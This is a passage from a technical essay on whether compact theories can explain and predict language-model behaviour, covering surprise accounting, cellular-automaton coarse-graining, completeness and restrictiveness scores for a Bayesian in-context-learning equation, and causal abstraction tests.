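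Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's activations in all layers as combinations of a limited set of features. The method treats each unit in a layer as responding only to its strongest feature, and counts the effects of all other features as error.

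The main experiments used a model that writes simple stories and has 33 million weights, while Llama is more than 200 times as big. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of a unit's input. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the input raised this to 80 percent but made its description of the activations about 20 percent less accurate. The method gives meaningful bounds within a single layer, but the errors over the whole model are still too large for any useful guarantee.

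Compact proofs are also a poor way to score many theories of behavior. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for judging how accurate and simple an explanation is, but notes that a useful bound generally requires an explanation of the network's causal mechanism. An equation that relates the examples in a prompt to the probability of an answer doesn't describe that mechanism, so it doesn't help prove a bound, even if its predictions are excellent.

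### Counting surprise instead of proving

ARC, which helped fund the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate if the digits have no hidden pattern. ARC wants to treat noise the same way, by assuming that it has no structure until someone points one out. The resulting estimate may need revision, but for the network that picks the largest of four numbers, it came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did. The cumulant propagation of Wu and colleagues also estimates what a proof would have to bound.

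Surprise accounting scores an explanation, even one that proves nothing, by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits of surprise that remain once someone knows it. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output could have been true or false, so 256 true outputs amount to 256 bits of surprise. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which gives true three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, and each true output now carries only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. More patterns follow:

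| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns show that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. The circuit therefore computes "X or not X", which is always true. The pattern of NOT gates compresses the circuit very little by itself and helps only when combined with the last pattern, so a partial theory can look worthless until someone completes it.

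This example is a problem for the objector. The circuit diagram fully specifies the circuit, and its owner had it before seeing the first row of the table, yet having it removed none of the surprise. Running all 256 input combinations is easy and establishes the same fact, as the objector may answer, but a circuit of the same design with 80 inputs would have about 10^24 combinations, far too many to run. The explanation for that circuit would take only 239 bits by ARC's method of counting.

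Under surprise accounting, the objector can also turn out to be right. If a network has memorized a list of facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. Some behavior may be like this, with nothing for a theory to compress. So far ARC has worked out the method for small cases such as this circuit. For large networks, it hopes to have a computer search for the explanation with the lowest total.

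### Systems that can only be run

*AI and World Models* claims that the only way to predict a large network is to run it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram made a general version of this claim in the 1980s. He called a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after many steps takes about as much work as carrying out all of those steps. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Wolfram suggested that such processes are the reason complex systems are so hard to model.

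His main evidence came from cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new color based on its own color and its two neighbors' colors. Three cells can have eight color patterns, and a rule assigns a new color to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Eight bits can specify any of them. But some of the rules produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. A process can therefore have a very short description and still take a long time to predict.

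Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that Wolfram's pessimism assumes people want to know the color of every cell. Physicists usually want something coarser, such as the pressure of a gas instead of the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore tried to coarse-grain the 256 rules by grouping cells into blocks, keeping only a summary of each block, and finding a new rule that predicts later summaries from earlier ones. They required the new rule to be exactly right for every starting row, and succeeded for 240 of the 256.

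Their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, works through rule 146, which produces a seemingly random pattern. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbors read 111, 100 or 001, and becomes 0 otherwise. The coarse-graining has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of three cells. Call a block black if it reads 111 and white if it reads anything else.
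2. Run rule 146 for three steps and label the blocks again.
3. Compare the labels. A block is black now exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were black before.

The last line is itself a very simple cellular automaton, rule 128. It works because three adjacent 1s can arise under rule 146 only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier. Those need seven 1s two steps earlier and nine 1s three steps earlier, which is the block and both of its neighbors. If any of those nine cells is 0, the middle block cannot be 111 after three steps. For example, if the nine cells start as 111 111 011, the middle seven become 1111000 after one step, the middle five become 11010 after two, and the middle block is 000 after three.

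Someone who knows rule 128 can therefore tell, without running rule 146, that a solid stretch of 300 black cells will be gone within 150 steps, but they learn nothing about the speckled pattern around it. Changing one cell in that pattern can alter the later pattern without limit, but the coarse forecast stays the same if no block changes its label.

The reply is weaker for the rules that matter most to Wolfram's claim. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 has been proved irreducible, but its simplest coarse-graining is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so if black stands for 01010 and white for everything else, all blocks are white after the first step. *Prediction* (2010), which cites this research, overstates the result when it describes rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a 14-color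 automaton that can imitate all others. For one way of completing its rule, a four-color coarse-graining tracks its lasting structures and ignores everything else. They could not coarse-grain 16 of the 256 rules, possibly because they lacked the computing power.

These results show that some predictions can be made without running a system, even when only running it gives every detail. They don't show that a useful summary exists for a language model, which has no simple rule that repeats across a row of identical cells. They do suggest how to test a proposed summary. For example, a theory that uses only the number of examples in a prompt treats all prompts with the same number alike. Someone with the weights can check whether the network also treats them nearly alike. If it doesn't, the theory has left out something that affects the network's behavior.

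### Real patterns

When several summaries of a system work, the patterns they describe might be real or only convenient for the observer. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett, whose view of belief Futrell and Mahowald follow, proposed a test based on compression. He considered pictures made of black and white dots, some of which showed a row of black squares partly hidden by random errors. He counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. The description may contain mistakes, as long as it is still shorter once the corrections are added, which is the same calculation as for the 1,000 answers.

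Dennett also discussed the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. A player who knows about gliders can predict where one will be after 400 steps if nothing gets in its way. The game's rule is stated only in terms of single cells and determines what each will do, but it would be odd to deny that gliders exist or that the player knows something about them.

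Dennett's test counts against the strong form of the redundancy objection, that a theory adds no knowledge. A theory that shortens the record of a model's answers captures a regularity in them, which is a fact about the model whether or not anyone has the weights. But the test is easy to pass. The theory with four numbers would save bits after about 121 answers. Dennett also accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, with different amounts of error, and both be right. So passing the test doesn't show that a theory is the best one available, or that the network works the way the theory suggests.

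### Networks that have absorbed the world

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare tic-tac-toe with Go to give a reason to expect that a trained network has no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly. Players have tried for centuries to explain good play in books, largely without success, because any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game.

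They argue that a network which can do what people do must be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from other facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. People recognize about 30,000 categories of objects and seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that matches them has to store such facts. In their view, only the recipe for the network is short. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, so they think anyone who wants to understand the network should study how it learns.

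The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay is more hopeful. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), she points out that some networks work just as well with only a fraction of their connections, and that researchers have predicted as many as 95 percent of a network's weights from the other 5 percent. This suggests that shorter descriptions exist. But 5 percent of Llama's weights would still be 400 million numbers, so this compression would save storage without giving anyone a theory to reason with.

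The argument from Go is convincing about a theory of everything a language model does, because such a theory would have to contain everything the model learned from its training texts, including what it learned about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording want a description that could itself play the game or recognize the objects. They argue that compressed approximations of systems that do these things tend to perform poorly.

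A theory of one behavior doesn't have to reproduce everything the model does. For example, the same short rule for subject–verb agreement covers sentences about balloons, cabinets and keys. A grammarian can predict whether GPT-2 will prefer "are" or "is" without knowing what else GPT-2 has learned about any of them. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a simplified model of how people move their eyes might make useful predictions. They doubt only that such models can capture abilities that depend on a complicated world.

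Concentrating on one behavior doesn't always avoid the problem. Choosing a Go move is one behavior, just as naming a country's capital is, but it depends on everything the model has absorbed about Go rather than on a list of capitals. A theorist can detect this by adding terms to the theory one at a time and recording how many bits of correction each one saves on new data. If the first few terms remove most of the corrections, a short theory is enough, as with tic-tac-toe. If each new term removes only a little and most of the corrections remain, as with Go, the theorist should use the weights.

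The same topic can contain both kinds of behavior. Whether an assistant refuses a medical question may depend on a few features of the request, such as how dangerous the drug is and whether the user claims to be a doctor. The dose it recommends depends on the drug, so a theory that predicted every dose would have to include much of a pharmacology textbook.

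## Scoring a theory's predictions against the network

A theory that compresses a model's behavior still has to predict it correctly, and anyone with the weights can check whether it does. Bigelow and colleagues derived the equation behind their S-shaped curve from stated assumptions, and it gives numerical predictions about real language models. This makes it a good candidate for a full test, since a critic can test the assumptions as well as the fit.

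### From Bayes' rule to an S-shaped curve

Bigelow and colleagues treat a language model as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some degree of belief in a hypothesis and revises it as evidence arrives. Here the hypothesis is that a certain persona applies, and the alternative is that it doesn't. The derivation has four steps:

1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In logarithms this becomes addition: the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the strength of the evidence.
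2. If every example in the prompt were equally strong evidence, N examples would add N times as much as one. Earlier experiments had found that later examples count for less, so the team assumes that the nth example adds A/n^α. Adding up N such terms gives roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), which they write as γ·N^(1−α).
3. The team assumes that the persona corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that the log-odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along it. Steering with strength m then adds a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Because this amount doesn't depend on the examples, they interpret it as a change in the model's prior belief, the one it has before any evidence.
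4. The probability that the model gives the persona's answer equals its belief in the persona.

Together these steps give the equation from the start of the report, log-odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α), where b is the prior log-odds without steering. The model switches to the persona when the log-odds pass 0, which happens at

N* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples. The switch comes at 16 examples, because √16 = 4 cancels the −4. Steering worth +2 raises the starting point to −2 and moves the switch to 4 examples. Steering worth −2 moves the switch to 36.

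Only the addition in step 1 comes from Bayes' rule. The exponent comes from observation, and the effect of steering comes from an assumption about activations. A statistician could have written the same equation as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, without assuming that the model has beliefs. A good fit is therefore evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds. It is much weaker evidence that the model has beliefs, or that steering changes the prior instead of acting like a fixed piece of extra evidence.

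### What the correlation of 0.98 measures

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted the equation separately for each model and each of the five sets of persona questions, using 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the model's probability of the persona's answer over 100 sampled prompts, so each fit relied on 72,500 prompts.

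Each pairing of a model with a question set had its own fitted values of a, b, γ and α. Four fitted numbers are few for 725 averages, but the 15 pairings together used 60.

They divided the steering strengths into ten groups of neighboring values, fitted the equation to nine groups and predicted the held-out tenth. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 for Qwen, the same as for Llama, and 0.97 for Gemma. The test mostly measured interpolation, because strengths between −1 and 1 were only 0.1 apart and a held-out group of three had fitted strengths close by on both sides. Only the groups at the two ends of the range required extrapolation, and no group contained a number of examples that was missing from the fitted data.

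A task without personas gives some evidence that the equation isn't limited to them. The team had Llama classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with examples in which the labels had swapped meanings. The model needed many more examples to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona, but the refitted equation still reached a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model shows readily without examples, such as an interest in science.

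The equation fails when steering is very strong. The log-odds should become extreme, but the model's answers drift toward 50 percent, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues measured strengths up to 10 and restrict the theory to a range where stronger steering keeps increasing the effect. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

Correlation is a lenient way to score such predictions. Suppose a network's log-odds are exactly −4 + √N, where N is the number of examples, and a mistaken theory predicts −5 + √N. The theory puts the switch at 25 examples instead of 16, and some of its probabilities are wrong by 24 percentage points. But its predictions correlate with the truth at 0.98 over the 25 values of N the team used, because both curves start near 0 and end near 1.

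The team also compared predicted and actual switch points, which is a more useful test for anyone who wants to know when a model will change its answers. The correlations were 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. Even on this test, a theory that always predicted the switch at twice the correct number of examples would have a perfect correlation, so a reviewer should also ask for the prediction errors.

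### How much of the achievable improvement a theory captures

Economists have developed a more informative score. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that it captures:

completeness = (error of the naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of the naive guess − lowest achievable error)

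If the error is 0.20 for the naive guess, 0.03 for the theory and 0 for the best possible predictor, the completeness is 0.17/0.20, or 85 percent. If the naive guess is the network's average probability and the error is the average squared difference, the mistaken theory with the switch at 25 examples scores 87 percent. A theory with the right switch point would score 100 percent, so the mistake can be detected from the completeness but not from the correlation.

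The lowest achievable error is hard to estimate in economics. In one of the paper's examples, researchers ask people what sure payment they would consider as good as a lottery with a given chance of a prize. Different people name different sums for the same lottery, so nobody can predict every answer from the lottery alone. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the limit with a lookup table that gives the best single prediction for each lottery, which works only if they have many answers per lottery.

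*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) applies the score to prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities and how much they value different sums of money. The naive guess was the lottery's average payout, with an error of 98.32. Prospect theory had an error of 63.75 and the lookup table 61.87, so the theory was 95 percent complete, with almost no room for improvement.

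Nobody has to estimate the lowest achievable error for a language model. It is zero, because one forward pass gives the exact probability of "yes" for any prompt. A reviewer can therefore calculate a theory's completeness exactly on whatever prompts they choose. The weights provide both an alternative to the theory's predictions and the exact probabilities used to score them. Researchers who study human choices never have exact probabilities for the choices they study.

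The reviewer can also look for the theory's worst cases with very little effort. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang 2025) describes researchers who trained an algorithm to find games in which a simple theory of how people play would fail, and then had to recruit people to play them. A reviewer with the weights can test each prompt where the theory might fail by running a forward pass.

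Zero error may be an unfair standard for a theory that, like this equation, ignores most of the prompt. Suppose the model gives the persona's answer a probability of 20 percent on half of all prompts with 16 examples and 80 percent on the other half. A theory that predicts 50 percent matches the average exactly but is off by 30 percentage points on every prompt. This matters for Bigelow and colleagues, who fitted their theory to averages over 100 prompts and note that it describes such averages better than it describes the raw data.

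A reviewer can measure the loss by calculating the theory's completeness on individual prompts twice, first against what the weights can predict and then against what anyone could predict from the theory's two inputs. In an invented example, the naive guess has an error of 0.20, the theory 0.11, and a table of averages for each combination of examples and steering 0.10. The theory then captures 45 percent of what the weights can predict, but 90 percent of what its inputs allow. A better formula with the same inputs could lower the error only from 0.11 to 0.10. To improve the theory much further, its author would have to add a variable, such as the wording of the question.

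### How much a theory rules out

A theory can be complete because it captures a regularity or because it can fit any data. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish these cases with a second score, restrictiveness, which measures how poorly a theory fits made-up data. They generate random data sets that obey a few basic rules, such as that people prefer a better lottery to a worse one. They then fit the theory to each data set and divide its error by the naive guess's error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A score of 0 means the theory fits all the made-up data perfectly, and a score of 1 means it fits them no better than the naive guess.

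Prospect theory scores only 0.29, although it has just three adjustable numbers in this version. On average, it removes 71 percent of the naive guess's error on data that no person produced. Removing some of the adjustable numbers gives simpler versions:

| Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Two for distorted probabilities, one for the value of money | 95% | 0.29 |
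| Two for distorted probabilities | 91% | 0.49 |
| One for the value of money | 18% | 0.81 |

Adding the parameter for the value of money to the version in the second row raises completeness by 4 points and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, which suggests that the parameter mostly adds flexibility.

Counting a theory's parameters can't replace this score, because theories with the same number of parameters can differ in the range of data they can fit. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of risky choice with two parameters each. One is so flexible that it often fits noisy data from the other theory better than that theory does. When the less flexible theory had generated the data, standard methods that penalize only the number of parameters identified it 48 percent of the time, which is about chance. A method based on description length, which also accounts for the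 range of data each theory can fit, identified it 99 percent of the time.

At a single steering strength, Bigelow and colleagues' equation has three free quantities, the starting point, γ and α, which can fit most smooth S-shaped curves. Matching one such curve is therefore weak evidence for the theory. But the equation also requires a given amount of steering to change the log-odds equally at every number of examples. A network would refute the theory if steering changed its log-odds much less after 25 examples than after none, or if its curve leveled off at 70 percent.

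To measure this, a reviewer could make up tables of 725 probabilities that rise with both examples and steering, fit the four numbers to each table, and calculate the average error relative to a naive guess. The result would depend on the choice of tables. Fudenberg, Gao and You, in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, find that theories look more restrictive over a continuous range of cases than over a finite set of points, so a reviewer should compare two theories only on the same set of cases.

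These scores can also support the objector's case. Liang points out that if researchers know the true rule, a theory containing only that rule is fully complete and as restrictive as possible. Liang sees a conflict between the scores only when researchers don't know the true rule or want one theory to cover settings with different rules. A network's weights are the true rule for its behavior, so they beat every theory on both scores. A theory's scores can therefore show whether it is good without showing that someone with the weights needs it.

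Another problem is that the usual version of completeness gives a theory credit for numbers that researchers fitted to the same kind of data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) fits nothing to the test data. She draws the adjustable numbers from the range that earlier studies support and scores the resulting predictions. Prospect theory keeps 66 percent of its fitted completeness. A rival, disappointment aversion, keeps only 3 percent, so nearly all its success came from fitting.

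The same test would work for the persona equation. A reviewer could draw values of a, b, γ and α from the range given by the 15 fits and predict the model's answers for a new persona before running the model on it. If the predictions were poor, the theory would predict the shape of the curve but not its position, and an engineer would have to run the model on each new persona to find the switch point.

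### A predictor with no theory in it

A small predictor trained on the network's answers to a few thousand prompts also takes less computation to use than the weights. One example is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It requires no hypothesis about beliefs or evidence and produces an answer in a fraction of a second. A theorist who defends an equation because it saves computation has to compare it with this kind of predictor as well as with the network.

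On the held-out data of Bigelow and colleagues, even a cruder method, linear interpolation, would do well. Suppose that one unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds. For a held-out group between strengths of −1 and 1, a straight line between the probabilities at the nearest fitted strengths on either side would be off by at most about 0.8 percentage points, according to the theory's own equation. High accuracy there shows that the S-shaped curve is smooth and roughly right, but it doesn't show that the equation predicts better than interpolation.

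The equation could still need less data. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a measure of this from earlier work, a theory's equivalent number of observations, which is how many past observations must be averaged to predict as well as the theory does. A similar measure for language models would count forward passes. If a theory with four parameters fitted to 500 runs predicts as well as a random forest trained on 20,000, the theory needs 19,500 fewer runs. If the forest needs only 600, the difference is just 100 runs.

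Extrapolation is a harder test for a learned predictor. A random forest averages outcomes it has already seen, so it can't continue a rising curve beyond its data. According to Liang, learned predictors beat economic theories of risk when the training and test data came from the same setting, but did worse when the settings differed and the test involved lotteries unlike those in the training data. This evidence is about people choosing between gambles, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true for language models. A researcher could find out by fitting a theory and a learned predictor on prompts with up to 32 examples, then comparing their predictions for prompts with 128.

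A learned predictor can also help improve a theory. Liang describes a study in which an algorithm was better than the leading theories at predicting how people play simple games. The researchers noticed that in the games only the algorithm got right, players were avoiding risk. When they added risk aversion to a simple theory, it predicted as well as the algorithm. For a language model, a theorist could first train the predictor on the theory's own inputs. If the predictor is more accurate than the theory, the theory's formula is wrong. If it is more accurate only when it also receives the wording or order of the examples, the theory is missing a variable.

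### Whether Bayesian theories can fail

Psychologists have long argued about whether data can count against a Bayesian theory. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that modelers can choose the prior beliefs, the strength of the evidence and the penalties for errors after they see the data. With that much freedom, modelers can fit a Bayesian model to almost any behavior and make the behavior look rational.

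The exponent α is an example of such freedom. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent evidence of equal strength would have α = 0. With b at −4 and γ at 1, this Bayesian would switch after 4 examples, while the model in the earlier calculation switches after 16. Setting α to 0.5 makes the theory fit the later switch, and other values would have made it fit a switch after 8 or 32 examples. The team had good reason from other studies to think that evidence accumulates slowly in language models, so they didn't invent α to make the theory fit here. But the way the curve rises with the number of examples can't count as a success for Bayes' rule. The additivity of examples and steering is a better test, because if it failed, no choice of the four numbers could make the theory fit.

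Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a different complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). According to Wu's *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), they wanted modelers to explain the representations and learning processes that Bayesian inference assumes, including where the hypotheses come from. The same complaint applies to the equation. The researchers supplied its two hypotheses, the persona and its absence, and the equation doesn't explain why a model should distinguish between them. A Bayesian theory of training would have to explain that.

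Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that the critics had not compared the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives. It is fair to ask for such a comparison, and both sides should make it. One alternative to the equation is a version in which steering makes each example count more. A researcher with the weights can score both versions on the same 725 averages and reject the worse one. This test answers the charge that Bayesian models are too flexible much better than a general defense of Bayesian modeling does.

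### Whether language models follow Bayesian rules

Another criticism is that language models break rules that every exact Bayesian reasoner must follow. If examples are independent and their order carries no information, rearranging them shouldn't change the prediction, but with language models it often does. Language models can also fail a related test, in which a model's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more observation.

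Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these results rule out exact Bayesian inference. They argue that critics should measure how much the violations worsen the predictions instead of treating any violation as a refutation. Their measure is the number of extra bits a predictor needs to encode the data, compared with an ideal Bayesian. Suppose the ideal prediction is 50 percent and the model gives 40 percent with the examples in one order and 60 percent in the other. Averaging the two predictions would require no extra bits, while using just one of them requires about 0.03 extra bits.

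They tested this on sequences of random symbols for which they could calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction exactly. After 256 symbols, the extra cost per prediction was:

| Model | Two possible symbols | Four possible symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |

Before scoring, they mixed 1 percent of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities, which protects a predictor from huge penalties for rare symbols.

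Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a simple non-Bayesian rule that predicts each symbol's frequency so far. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially after short sequences. However, the frequency rule is a weak baseline for short sequences, since it gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The difference in fit disappears as the sequence grows, because the two rules make nearly the same predictions.

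These results are good evidence that order effects don't make Bayesian theories worthless, but the losses aren't small for every purpose. A predictor that gives 42 percent to an event whose ideal probability is 50 percent also loses about 0.02 bits. That loss would barely matter for compressing text, but the eight-point error would matter to an engineer who needs probabilities accurate to within a few percentage points.

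The equation for personas has no term for the order of examples in a prompt, so any effect of order is an error in its predictions for individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues average over 100 sampled prompts, which removes most of this error from the score but not from the predictions an engineer would use. An engineer who has the weights can measure the error by reordering the examples in a prompt and recording how much the probability changes.

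### Testing whether the theory also describes the internals

A theory can predict a network's answers without describing how the network produces them. To test whether a theory also describes how, researchers use causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. They look for a mapping between the theory's quantities and parts of the network's activations, where changing a quantity has the same effect on the theory's output as changing the corresponding activations has on the network's.

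The usual test swaps values between two runs. With b at −4, γ at 1 and α at 0.5, the equation for personas would lead to a test like this:

1. Take one prompt with 4 examples and steering worth +2. Its log-odds are −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the persona's answer has a probability of 50 percent.
2. Take a second prompt with 36 examples and no steering. Its log-odds are −4 + 6 = 2, or 88 percent.
3. In the theory, replace the evidence of the first prompt with that of the second. The log-odds become −4 + 2 + 6 = 4, or 98 percent.
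4. In the network, copy the activations that supposedly carry the evidence from the second run into the first, and see whether the probability rises to 98 percent.

The predicted 98 percent differs from the result for either prompt, so copying the second prompt's answer wouldn't be enough to pass. The researchers repeat the test on many pairs of prompts and report how often the network and the theory agree. A theory that passes describes what would happen inside the network under changes that no prompt could make.

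Bigelow and colleagues have only part of this evidence. Their steering results show that moving the activations in one direction changes the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, which fits step 3 of their derivation. Steering typically worked in only one layer or a few, so the relevant quantity may be located in a specific part of the network. But they haven't shown that the network keeps a separate record of the evidence from the examples, and they don't establish how it would update one.

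*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full test. It studies versions of Gemma-2-9B that recommend flights. Over five rounds, the model sees which of three flights a user prefers and must work out how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. Researchers had trained one version on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the users' true choices.

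The version that learned from the Bayesian assistant matched the assistant's recommendations 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other version and a third for guessing. Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear readouts to recover approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the first. When they changed those beliefs directly in the first version, its recommendations shifted in the expected direction, but only partly, and no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. Moving beliefs from the first version into the second improved the second version's recommendations, but they remained worse than the first's.

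This is fairly good evidence that a network can contain something like Bayesian beliefs and use them. It is also a warning against relying on readouts alone, because how accurately the researchers could read a model's beliefs didn't predict how closely its choices followed the Bayesian ones. Both versions had been specially trained for the task, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models treat the examples in a prompt this way.

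Causal abstraction can also be too flexible. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers who allow any mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the original prompt from the activations, run the algorithm itself and then choose activations that produce the required output, so a match may reflect the mapping's computation rather than the network's.

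They demonstrated this with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do it, but with a flexible enough mapping they matched an algorithm for the task in 100 percent of the swaps.

Most researchers avoid overly flexible mappings by allowing only linear ones, which can't do much computation of their own. The restriction is sensible, but it depends on networks storing the relevant quantities linearly. Bigelow and colleagues make the same assumption when they derive the effect of steering, and their results with very strong steering show that it holds only within limits. A reviewer can check whether a mapping is too flexible by training the same kind of mapping on a copy of the network with random weights. If the theory passes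 the swap test there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence about what the network learned.

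## Testing a theory on other models and training runs

A team writing safety tests for a model still in training has only the current model's weights, which are one of many possible outcomes of training.

The objector can guess that the next model will behave like the last one. This is often reasonable, and running the old model takes little compute. But the guess is a claim about how training works, and it can be wrong. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) mentions a study of branches of one training run that differed only in their final data. The branches refused requests similarly after training on example answers, but differently after identical post-training.

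### Training more networks instead

A better reply from the objector is that researchers can train the other networks and examine them. This is good advice for those who study small networks, because they often train a hundred at a time.

Training many copies of a language model is much more expensive. Meta reports using about 1.46 million chip-hours to train Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training a hundred copies with different seeds would cost almost $300 million. Comparing ten versions of the training data, with a hundred copies for each, would cost ten times as much.

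Retraining may not reproduce the original network. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, researchers have found that image classifiers and small language models can diverge even when every seed is the same. One cause is numerical software whose results vary from run to run. Thinking Machines found this kind of variation in sampling.

Even with the weights of a hundred networks and the ability to run each one on any prompt, a safety team needs a theory to predict how a network outside that set will behave. The theory has to say what the hundred networks have in common and why the other one should share it. Training more networks is an excellent way to test such a theory, but not a substitute for one.

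### Predicting networks from their training data

Lillicrap and Kording advised researchers to study how networks learn. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formal theory that predicts the outputs of small transformers throughout training, without using their weights.

In the simplest of the three settings, the network predicts the next ball in a sequence of colored balls drawn from an urn. All the training sequences come from a fixed set of urns, each with a randomly chosen mixture of balls. The other two settings have the same structure. In one, the network infers a linear relationship between numbers from examples, and in the other it learns which of two labels an item has.

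The theory assumes that a network combines two strategies:

- The memorizing predictor knows every urn used in training. It uses the balls drawn so far to judge which urn they came from, and averages the urns' mixtures accordingly.
- The generalizing predictor treats every possible mixture as equally likely in advance. It counts the balls of each color, adds one to each count and divides by the new total.

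Suppose all balls are red or blue and training used only two urns, one 90 percent red and the other 20 percent red. After three red balls and one blue, the memorizing predictor assigns a 92 percent probability to the first urn and gives the next ball an 84 percent chance of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67 percent. Now suppose the balls come from a new urn that is half red, and 50 of the first 100 are red. The generalizing predictor correctly gives the next ball a 50 percent chance of being red, while the memorizing predictor gives it 20 percent because the second urn is the closer match of the two used in training.

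The memorizing predictor is therefore better on the training urns and worse on new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on few tasks behave like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behave like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network generalizes at first and memorizes later, so further training makes it worse at new tasks.

To explain this, they treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two strategies:

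log-odds of memorizing = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training data. ΔK is the penalty for the memorizing predictor's greater complexity. To measure complexity, the team compresses the code and data that each predictor needs and counts the bits. The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so its penalty grows with the number of urns. If the log-odds correspond to a probability p, the theory predicts that the network's output will be p times the memorizing predictor's output plus (1 − p) times the generalizing predictor's.

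The theory has three fitted numbers. γ sets how strongly training data favors the better-fitting strategy, and α makes each step count for less than the one before. The third number, β, is an exponent inside ΔK that sets how heavily the network penalizes complexity:

ΔK = log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

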